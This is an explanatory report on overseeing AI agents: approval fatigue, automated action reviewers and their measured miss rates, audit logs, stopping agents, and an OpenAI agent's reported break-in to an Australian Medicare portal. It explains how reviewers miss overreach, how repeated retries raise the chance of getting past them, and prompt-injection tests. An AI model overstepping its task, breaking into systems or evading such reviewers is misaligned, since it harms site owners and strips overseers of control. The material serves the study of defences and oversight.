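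Operators also can't rely on reviewers to notice when they are unsure. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied tests didn't detect. People fixed 28 of 71 such defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they rated their confidence in the finished code 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes for the defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed.

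A visible failure seemed to restore attention briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained after the team adjusted for difficulty. Operators might produce a similar effect by occasionally inserting a fake dangerous request and telling the reviewer afterwards whether she caught it. None of these studies tested that, and the effect might fade just as quickly.

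## Automated reviewers in place of the human approver

Testers approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the company's automated reviewer blocked most of them. A model's attention doesn't fade over a long session. But unlike a policy engine, which applies fixed tests, a model has to interpret what the user wanted and what an action would do, and it can get either wrong.

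### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, puts each proposed action through up to three checks. The first is a set of fixed rules that allows tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and any action the user's rules allow. But auto mode ignores the user's broadest rules, such as those that allow every Python command, because they would exempt the most dangerous commands from review.

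Edits to files inside the project folder take effect without review, since developers can inspect and undo them through version control. Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, goes to a classifier, a separate Claude model. The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer on whether to block the action, under instructions to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the classifier considers the same material again, reasoning step by step, and may allow the action.

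The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for its own action. It also doesn't receive tool results, where planted instructions usually arrive. A separate scanner checks those results and warns the agent about suspicious text. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier therefore can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or invented it. But the classifier performed worse on real cases of overreach when Anthropic also gave it the explanations and results. A version that received only tool calls missed the fewest of these cases, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

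The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and rules for judging consent. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code repository), and the agent tries to delete branches on the shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine.

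When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode escalates to a person. In the March version, it ended the run if no one was available.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic reports two error rates:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless actions blocked}}{\text{all harmless actions}}, \qquad \text{false negative rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions allowed}}{\text{all harmful actions}}$$

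In the cost calculation for approval requests, these are $f$ and $1-c$.

| Test set | Error | Quick answer alone | Quick answer, then reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overreaching actions | Harmful actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Harmful actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning step cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 calls, but it also clears about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the quick answer had flagged.

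A miss rate of 17% corresponds to nine of the 52 actions. With $\hat{p} = 9/52$, $n = 52$ and $z = 1.96$, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}} \approx 9\% \text{ to } 30\%$$

The true miss rate could therefore be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the reported one. For the synthetic leaks, the same formula gives a much narrower range of 4.4% to 7.3%.

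The interval covers only sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they exclude overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also seems to have used this set to tune the quick answer and choose the classifier's inputs, which tends to make results look better than they would on new cases.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history.

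Even if the classifier missed 30% of harmful actions, it would cost less than human review in the earlier example, where a harmful action would cost 10,000 dollars and asking a person cost 9.54 dollars per action. The classifier would cost 3.08 dollars per action at that miss rate, or 1.78 dollars at Anthropic's error rates, plus the price of running the model in either case. But if a harmful action could cost 10 million dollars, the classifier's misses alone would cost 1,700 dollars per action at Anthropic's error rates, while denying every such action would cost 19.98 dollars. The catch rates come from different sets of actions, so the comparison is rough.

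### What changed by autumn 2026

Anthropic first released auto mode as a research preview on one business plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. New enterprise sessions still started with manual approval in September, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. By late November, Anthropic's documentation listed auto mode as the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law. Many people therefore now use an automated reviewer without having chosen one.

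Anthropic also added hard denials for actions that the classifier should never approve, even if the user asks. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets outside the user's environment. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. In Anthropic's configuration guide, soft denials rank below hard ones, and an exception or a specific request can lift a soft denial. For example, the agent may overwrite a branch's shared history if the user asks for exactly that, but not if the user only asks it to clean up the repository.

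Companies can add hard and soft denials in plain English. But a hard denial works only if the model classifies an action as covered by it, and a developer's exception can override a company's soft denial. Anthropic describes this combination as "not a hard policy boundary". For actions that must never run, it recommends fixed deny rules, which Claude Code checks before it runs the classifier.

The classifier also enforces limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". It rereads the conversation at each check instead of storing the limit as a rule, so the limit can be lost when the conversation is compacted, as Anthropic warns. Yue's instruction to her email agent could also have been lost this way under the classifier.

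The limits of three blocks in a row or twenty in a session haven't changed. When an interactive session reaches either limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the pending action. In an unattended run, Claude Code now refuses the action but lets the agent keep working, which gives the agent more chances to propose something the classifier misses. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be 43% in three attempts and 84% in ten. Real attempts are related, so the risk rises with more attempts, but not necessarily by these amounts.

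Anthropic has loosened at least one default rule too. In March, the classifier blocked changes pushed straight to a repository's main branch. By October it allowed them unless their content broke another rule. A company that wants the old restriction has to add it.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also measured harm in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for it. A 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. Unrequested harm at that level or above appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode. The rate was lower under auto mode at every severity level Anthropic tested.

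Auto mode was still optional at the time, so the groups may have differed in their users and tasks. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, quotes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who turns off auto mode when he works on production systems and checks each call by hand. If many people do this, the manual sessions included more work that could cause serious harm.

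A made-up example shows how large such a difference would have to be. Suppose that, in both modes, 10% of flagged sessions involving production systems and 1% of other flagged sessions contain serious harm. Production work would then have to make up 59% of flagged manual sessions and 16% of flagged auto mode sessions to produce Anthropic's figures. That difference is large but plausible if people switch modes for this kind of work.

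Other differences could push the result either way. Auto mode sessions run longer without interruption, which leaves more time for something to go wrong and would make auto mode look worse. In manual mode, users' broad allow rules stay active, so some harmful commands in the "manual" sessions may have run without anyone being asked. If so, part of auto mode's advantage would come from suspending those rules rather than from the classifier's judgement. Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval. A fairer test would compare sessions from before and after the August change among people who had never chosen a mode.

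### Codex Auto-review

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's equivalent for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works in a sandbox, and a second Codex agent decides whether to allow actions outside it. In OpenAI's illustration of internal use, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and denies seven. The agent finds another way in four of those seven cases and stops to ask the user in three, whereas manual approval would have stopped it 720 times.

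According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, this reviewer receives tool results and the agent's visible messages, which auto mode's classifier does not, but it doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up, as long as it changes nothing. It could therefore find out where the job identifier in Anthropic's example came from, but it can also encounter planted text and the agent's own arguments.

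In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This shows that it rarely blocks actions that users would approve, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because people approve nearly everything. On synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. Across all attack categories, it caught 90.2% of prompt injections, though Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer's 9.7% miss rate for overreach doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's, whose 17% miss rate comes from real cases.

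Codex stops its current work after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a denial once, for that exact action only, and the reviewer may still refuse. This override is much narrower than the "always approve" button on many approval requests. OpenAI warns that a model hiding its intentions could write a harmless-looking request, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't monitor.

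### Google's plain-language rules

Google's semantic governance policies apply the same idea to company rules. As Google explains, an administrator writes rules in ordinary English, and a language model judges each proposed tool call against them and against the user's request. If a call fails either check, the gateway between the agent and its model removes it and sends a denial message instead. The only verdicts are allow and deny, so a company that wants a supervisor to review doubtful refunds has to build that step separately.

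Google gives the example of a rule against automatic refunds above 75 dollars, which blocks a refund of 89. A Cedar rule would do this with less computation and give the same result every time. A language model is more useful where a rule depends on meaning. Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* describes a finance agent that may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. No fixed test can reliably recognise those results once the agent has paraphrased them in an email.

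The feature is still in preview. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer, told Help Net Security that verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them, and recommended trying the policies without enforcement first. The policies don't cover streamed responses, which reach the agent piece by piece as the model writes them. Google presents the policies as an addition to access controls and doesn't report error rates.

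| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Google's semantic governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Those that fixed rules don't settle, except edits inside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or other set limits | Tool calls in responses that aren't streamed |
| Material the model receives | User's messages, tool calls, project instructions | Conversation, tool calls and tool results | Request, chat history, list of tools, company rules |
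| After repeated refusals | Asks the user, if one is present | Stops the current work | No limit described |
| Reported misses | 17% of real overreach, 5.7% of synthetic leaks | 9.7% of synthetic overreach | None published |

### Outside tests

Anthropic commissioned two outside tests of auto mode. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that the classifier missed, and Anthropic improved the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had received and on others it had not. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

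The other company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. These results give little evidence about which reviewer is better, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Auto-review cut the success rate against OpenAI's model by about 70%, from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the result.

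*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested auto mode on tasks whose permitted scope was deliberately left unclear, and found that it missed far more harmful actions than Anthropic had reported.

A reviewer that reads only a command can also miss what the command does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the command for itself. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows a model the effects, and undoes the changes if the model rejects them. On 102 tasks with a hidden harmful effect, the harm occurred in 7.8% of them with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only about 1% of harmless but otherwise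 identical tasks.

The team that designed Caper also designed this test. They ran auto mode with a different company's model as the classifier, so the comparison doesn't measure Anthropic's product. Caper also works only for effects that software can undo, such as a deleted file, and not for a refund or a sent email.

### What automated review gains and loses

The main case for automated review is its steady attention over long sessions. It also leaves people more time for other work. Vorwerck reports that Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default.

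Some of the evidence for these benefits is weaker than it looks. Anthropic says that auto mode denied something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But false positives alone could account for that figure, because at a false positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

Automated reviewers can also be too strict. *SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) tested language models in 30 configurations on 106 proposed actions in areas such as finance and medicine. The models allowed 1.0% of the unsafe actions but held back 28.1% of the authorised ones. The labels are open to dispute, and the second figure rose to 41.1% when the majority view of three human raters replaced the paper's own answers. The models did worst when an action resembled a famous failure but the records showed that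 the risk had been dealt with. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from ordinary coding, where few actions look alarming, so a company that uses such a reviewer for payments or medical notices might see many more false alarms.

Serdar and Mertayak also found that a model could give different answers to the same case across five trials, even when most of its answers were right. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences, including auto mode, on tool calls that a task didn't need, and weighted each wrongly allowed call by the harm it could do. Scores changed when a different model made the decisions and when the team repeated the same questions. An operator who tests a case once therefore can't assume that the reviewer will decide it the same way next week, as she could with a fixed rule.

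A reviewer may also share the agent's mistakes. If the agent reads "clean up old branches" as permission to delete shared work, a similar model may read it the same way. Claude Code's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5, but it can fall back to the agent's own model if Sonnet 5 is unavailable. Hiding the agent's explanations keeps the agent from persuading the classifier, but it doesn't help if both misunderstand the user. The 52 overreaching actions came from Claude, so the 17% miss rate already includes some shared mistakes. Nobody has separated these from mistakes that another company's model would also make as the reviewer.

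OpenAI argues for a separate reviewer because the main agent is under pressure to finish the task and may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. A second agent whose only job is to judge the action doesn't have that pressure. This is a good reason to separate the roles even when both agents use similar models, but giving them different goals doesn't remove blind spots the models may share.

Users can also find it hard to learn why the reviewer made a decision. When Claude Code blocks an action, the stated reason is often only the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". When it approves an action, it shows no message. Michael and Roesner found signs that another Claude product had silently reviewed an action that its user had asked to approve personally. Google's system is more transparent because it logs the model's reasons along with its verdicts.

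Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. With manual approval, a particular person agreed to a particular action. With auto mode, Anthropic supplies the classifier and its default rules, the company may add its own, and the user may never have known about the action. Gusto's engineer says the user is "still responsible for what happens". That is reasonable for someone who chose auto mode and knows its error rates, but less fair to someone who got it by default. Manual approval has the same problem if people click through hundreds of requests, because it holds them responsible for decisions they never really made.

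### Actions that still need a person

Anthropic still advises people to manually review high-stakes changes to production systems, and its documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety. When a single mistake could cost millions, even a small miss rate is too high to rely on the classifier alone.

Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company and Anthropic customer, use fixed rules to ban the most dangerous commands and leave other decisions to Claude Code's classifier. At Garner Health, another customer, a platform engineering manager told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An "ask" rule would be firmer, because Claude Code applies it before the classifier and always asks the user. However, the rule matches the command as written, so the same action in a different form can still go to the classifier.

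## What operators can see, stop and prove afterwards

Some harmful actions will run, whether a rule, a person or a model decides what to allow. The operator then has to find out what happened, stop the agent, repair the damage and establish who approved the action. How much of this the operator can do depends largely on what the runtime recorded at the time.

### The record of one refund

Jin and colleagues include repudiation in their list of threats, meaning that after a failure nobody can determine which tool call or decision caused it. Their remedy is to have the runtime write a structured record of each event. For the shop's 120-dollar refund, a useful record might look like this (the details are invented):

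| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Customer-service agent, release 3.2, session 8841 |
| User | Customer 5520, logged in |
| Tool and arguments | Refund, order 2047, 120 dollars, original card |
| Facts the engine used | Order belongs to customer 5520; no earlier refunds |
| Rule | "Refunds from 50 to 500", policy version 14 |
| Decision | Ask, 10:02:11 |
| Approver | Supervisor 17, approved this exact call at 10:09:40 |
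| Execution | Sent to the payment service at 10:09:41 |
| Effect observed | Payment service confirms 120 dollars paid, reference R-7719 |

The record should include the facts because, if a faulty lookup gave the wrong owner for order 2047, only the recorded fact would point to the cause. The last entry should come from the payment service, since an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, a log listed three items in a cart that held two.

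The runtime should record the decision before the call runs and the effect afterwards. If it crashes in between, the record will contain an execution time but no effect. The shop then needs to check with the payment service whether the money was sent, because repeating the call could pay the customer twice.

Operators need records of refused calls too, because a run of denied refunds just above the limit may be the first sign that someone is manipulating the agent. VeriWeave Govern, by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, logs every outcome, along with the engine's reasons and its assessment of each piece of evidence. A reviewer can then tell a missing document from one that was out of date, unsigned or contradicted by another.

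### Detecting changes to the log

A supervisor who approved a fraudulent refund might want to edit the record. VeriWeave Govern makes such edits detectable by linking each record to the one before:

$$h_i = \text{SHA256}(h_{i-1} \parallel R_i)$$

Here $R_i$ is the $i$-th record, $h_{i-1}$ is the fingerprint stored with the previous record, and $\parallel$ joins the two. SHA256 is a standard function that turns any data into a short fingerprint. If someone changes 120 dollars to 20 in a record, it no longer matches its fingerprint. Replacing the fingerprint breaks the link to the next record, so the person would have to recompute every later fingerprint.

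A person with full control of the log can do that. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues acknowledge that the chain protects the history only if the operator keeps a recent fingerprint somewhere else or signs the records with a secret key. The shop could send the latest fingerprint to its auditor every hour, so that at most the last hour's records could be changed without detection. A signing key gives little protection if it is stored on the same machine as the log.

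The chain also can't reveal events that were never logged. If the agent's script issues a refund by contacting the payment service directly, the log contains no record of it and every fingerprint still matches. The shop would find the refund only by comparing its log with the payment service's own records.

### Replaying old decisions

Because a policy engine is deterministic, an investigator can check an old decision by evaluating the call again. If version 14 of the refund policy returned "ask" the first time, it should return "ask" again when given the saved arguments, facts and evaluation time. If it doesn't, either the engine has changed or something is wrong with the record. The record must include the policy version because a decision that was correct in March may break a rule adopted in April.

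The shop can also run old calls through a proposed policy, such as one that raises the limit for automatic refunds from 50 to 150 dollars. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest listing every call whose decision would change, so that the operator sees which ones would now be allowed, referred to a person or denied. The 120-dollar refund would move from "ask" to "allow". If supervisors rejected nine refunds that the new policy would pay automatically, the shop can examine those nine before adopting the policy.

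This test can't show how people and agents would react to a new rule. Customers who learn of the new limit may start asking for 149 dollars, and the old logs don't contain those requests. A proposed rule may also need a fact that nobody recorded, such as the age of the customer's account. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues therefore also describe a shadow mode, in which the new rule runs on live calls without affecting them. Shadow mode supplies the missing facts but still doesn't show how people would respond once the rule took effect.

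Their system can also work out what would have changed a decision by rerunning the engine on altered versions of the call, and it attaches the results to the record. For the refund, the results could show that the engine would have allowed 40 dollars and denied 501. An employee asked to justify a refusal could use these results instead of having a language model invent an explanation afterwards.

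### Why the agent proposed it

The engine's reasons explain why the refund needed approval, but not why the agent proposed it. The customer may have had a valid complaint, the agent may have misread the delivery date, or someone may have planted an instruction in the order notes. All three would produce the same call and decision.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents are in some ways easier to follow than human employees, because software can automatically keep detailed records of what they do, but it also describes current agents as black boxes. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction between visibility, which concerns who uses an agent, where, how and for what purpose, and explainability, which concerns why a system produced a particular output.

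An operator can also log the agent's written reasoning, which may contain a useful lead, such as a mention of the planted note. But the text may not reflect what determined the action, and it can be long. *Governing AI Agents* cites Shavit and colleagues' observation that agents may produce thousands of words for each action.

A better test is to run the agent again on its saved input with the suspicious note removed. Since the model's output varies, the investigator would need many runs with and without the note. If the agent proposes the refund in 18 of 20 runs with the note and 2 of 20 without it, the note probably mattered. This test is possible only if the runtime saved the model's whole input and the operator still has access to the same model version. An approval record is simpler to use. Whatever led the agent to ask, the record shows that the supervisor's account approved 120 dollars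 for order 2047.

### Stopping an agent and repairing the damage

Once the payment service has paid the refund, stopping the agent doesn't reverse the payment. Each control has a different use at that point.

| Control | What it can still do after an action has run | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Reveal the action and trigger a response | Prevent the action it has just detected |
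| Interruption | Prevent the agent's next actions | Recall a request that another service has accepted |
| Revoking credentials | Make services refuse later requests | Recover data the agent has already copied |
| Undoing effects | Restore a file or reverse a payment, if the service allows it | Make a recipient forget a message |

The damage depends on how quickly the agent works and how long the response takes. If an agent performs $r$ harmful actions a minute, each costing $v$, and the operator needs $t$ minutes to stop it after the alarm, the further loss is

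$$r \times t \times v$$

If an agent pays six 45-dollar refunds a minute and a supervisor takes two minutes to read an alert and press stop, the agent pays out another 540 dollars in that time. An alarm that pauses the agent automatically prevents this loss, but a false alarm then interrupts legitimate work. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing an agent this way when its activity is unusually consequential, then letting it resume once the deployer has verified that the user approved the activity. They compare this to a bank suspending an account when it suspects fraud.

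A stop command has to work from wherever the operator is, which Yue's did not, and it has to reach everything the agent has started, including any sub-agents it launched to do parts of its task. Chan and colleagues warned in 2024 that operators might have to stop these sub-agents separately and lacked methods for determining when an agent had created one. A runtime can keep a list of the sub-agents it starts itself, but the list won't include one that the agent starts by calling an outside service from a script.

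Revoking an agent's credentials works even when the operator can't find every process, because services will reject the agent's requests. However, some services accept an access token until it expires without checking whether it has been revoked. If the operator issues tokens that last ten minutes, those services will accept a revoked token for at most that long.

An operator's ability to repair an agent's mistake depends on what they prepared beforehand. They can restore code from version control and deleted email from a trash folder. Reversing a refund requires a second transaction, which may need the customer's agreement. If the operator lets the agent do this, the runtime should check the new transaction like any other call, because an agent that misunderstood the first transaction may well misunderstand the second.

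### Three proposals from 2024 and their progress

Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways for companies, governments and the public to learn how people use agents. They did not test these options or call for anyone to adopt them immediately.

An agent identifier shows others that they are dealing with an agent, and possibly which one. It could be a short header on a request to an online service, like the one a web browser sends. It could link to an "agent card" that lists the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the companies responsible for it. With such a card, the payment service could refuse the shop's agent if it lacked certain security checks, and a fraud investigator would know whom to contact.

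Real-time monitoring checks activity as it happens and doesn't have to store any of it, just as a chat filter can delete an abusive message without keeping a transcript. This was important to businesses that didn't want a model provider to hold their confidential data. Chan and colleagues thought monitoring would work best for clear rules, such as limits on tools or usage, since the software has to decide immediately. Monitoring could also compare agents, which is useful because one agent moving money quickly may be harmless but thousands doing so at once could overload a market.

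Activity logs can reveal problems that nobody knew to look for at the time. Chan and colleagues wanted logs to become more detailed only as risk increases, because an agent's activities may reveal almost as much about its user as watching the user would. They also proposed limiting who can read which records. A regulator might see totals by default and need a specific reason, or an outside adjudicator's approval, to see a named person's records.

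Logging has spread furthest since then. Amazon's gateway records each policy decision, and Google's plain-language policies log the model's reasons with its verdicts. Claude Code can send activity data to an operator's own monitoring software through OpenTelemetry, a common open format. The automated reviewers in Claude Code and Codex do some of the monitoring that Chan and colleagues described, but they judge one agent's actions at a time and don't look for patterns across thousands of agents.

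Identifiers seem to have made less progress. Microsoft's toolkit checks identities when agents on different machines exchange messages, but this helps only among systems that use it. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had no reliable way to tell which requests to its public interface belonged to the same agent session, so even the model's supplier saw many customers' agents as separate calls. Chan and colleagues had also recognised that anyone running a downloadable model on their own hardware could omit identifiers.

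### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic made that admission in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the study that an earlier section described from press reports. The study compares Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Users with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

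Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but they don't show that experienced users supervise better, because the study counted interruptions and didn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped.

Several other things could raise the interruption rate. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that new users started with manual approval because Claude Code required it by default at the time. People who approve each action can correct the agent by refusing a request, which may make an interruption unnecessary. If they later turn the requests off, they have to interrupt the agent to make the same correction.

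The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These people may have been more willing to rely on automatic approval from the start.

People seem to have interrupted mostly to steer the work. Of 500,000 interruptions sorted by a language model, 32% were classified as users supplying missing technical context or corrections, and 17% as responses to the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. In other common cases, users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Preventing a dangerous action isn't among the listed reasons, but the list isn't exhaustive and some corrections may have prevented harm.

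The length of a turn also limits what operators can achieve by watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to step in. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people watch a screen closely for that long.

Interruption therefore looks like a different kind of supervision, suited to work that goes wrong slowly and can be undone. Software development often meets both conditions, and Anthropic acknowledges this when it warns that the shift may be slower or take another form in fields where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it. A refund or a leaked document meets neither condition. Giving up manual approval may still reduce safety less than it seems to, since the testers in Anthropic's later experiment approved most of the dangerous commands anyway.

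Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 from August to December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Fewer interventions could mean that staff were less attentive or that they had less to correct, so the rate is a poor measure of supervision whether it rises or falls.

The study also examined nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface. A model classified 87% of calls on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. It labeled only 0.8% of all calls irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 calls. These estimates are rough because the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, and it had no information about whether a customer had someone review the work later.

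Anthropic concludes that governments shouldn't require a person to approve every action an agent takes and should ask whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from rules that interrupt them less. The evidence on approval fatigue supports its objection to requiring approval for every action, but the study provides no evidence that monitoring would work better for the most harmful ones.

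### A break-in found 54 days later

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. The latest detailed account, Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), was published on 1 December and is based on nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health-statistics institute, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a reporting portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

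According to OpenAI's later email to Services Australia, which runs the portal, the agent found it could send instructions to the server through the public reporting page without a password. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed personal information or patient records. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that the copied health statistics were aggregated.

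| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days after the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented it by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | Prime minister's office and national security bodies have been informed | 92 |

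Infobae dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in US time. OpenAI discovered the break-in only when it went back over what Information Age describes as billions of training and evaluation runs. The records had existed for nearly two months before anyone noticed what they contained.

Of the 83 days before OpenAI told Services Australia, 54 passed before OpenAI's security team knew and 29 passed after. OpenAI then emailed an address for tips from the public, which staff checked once a day, and the email waited almost 36 hours. Better monitoring would have shortened only the first delay. Shortening the others would take a reporting deadline and a contact who will read the report. An agent identifier might have helped if OpenAI's systems had attached one to every request and Services Australia had been looking for it.

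Keeping the logs was still essential. Chan and colleagues mention that in 2024 one Google service for customers who wanted no logging deleted its records after 72 hours. A 72-hour limit would have erased the evidence of the June break-in more than seven weeks before the August review.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company's response had not been good enough. According to Infobae, he said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm if they use the internet in unexpected ways, and that this had let it alert New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours. Such an alarm suits the problem because unexpected internet use is a clear violation that software can detect immediately. But the claim comes from the company under investigation, and the 48 hours don't show how long that agent had access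 before anyone noticed.

At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. He said it had found no similar cases involving Australian sites. Such a search requires stored logs. Its result is reassuring only to the extent that the search could recognise an intrusion, since an agent's individual requests can look like ordinary research.

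### Binding rules and advice

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its requirements for records and human oversight apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. They would probably not cover a shop's refund agent. The provider is responsible for most of the design work. This is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. An operator that builds an agent for its own use can also be a provider.

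Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Other articles require companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases. That would have been long enough for OpenAI's review to find a break-in that was 54 days old. Article 12 doesn't require a hash chain or, for most systems, a list of fields like the one in the refund record.

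Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The article doesn't require a person to approve every action, so a company that asks staff to approve hundreds of unreadable commands may satisfy it less well than one that asks rarely and explains each action clearly.

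These duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues cite Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 as the law that changed the schedule. Some trade coverage still gives the old date, 2 August 2026. A policy engine can also apply the wrong date if it treats a law as in force once it is published, so VeriWeave Govern records both dates. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies, and an agent's logs may count as personal data under it. An operator therefore has to justify how much it records and how long it keeps the logs.

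By the end of November 2026, Australia had announced new duties for AI companies but not imposed them, with legislation due in 2027. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require AI companies to report immediately when their models "go rogue". But EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review recommends only that officials consider reporting deadlines, and sets no rule or start date. The government's statement also did not specify the penalties or define what counts as a model acting out of control.

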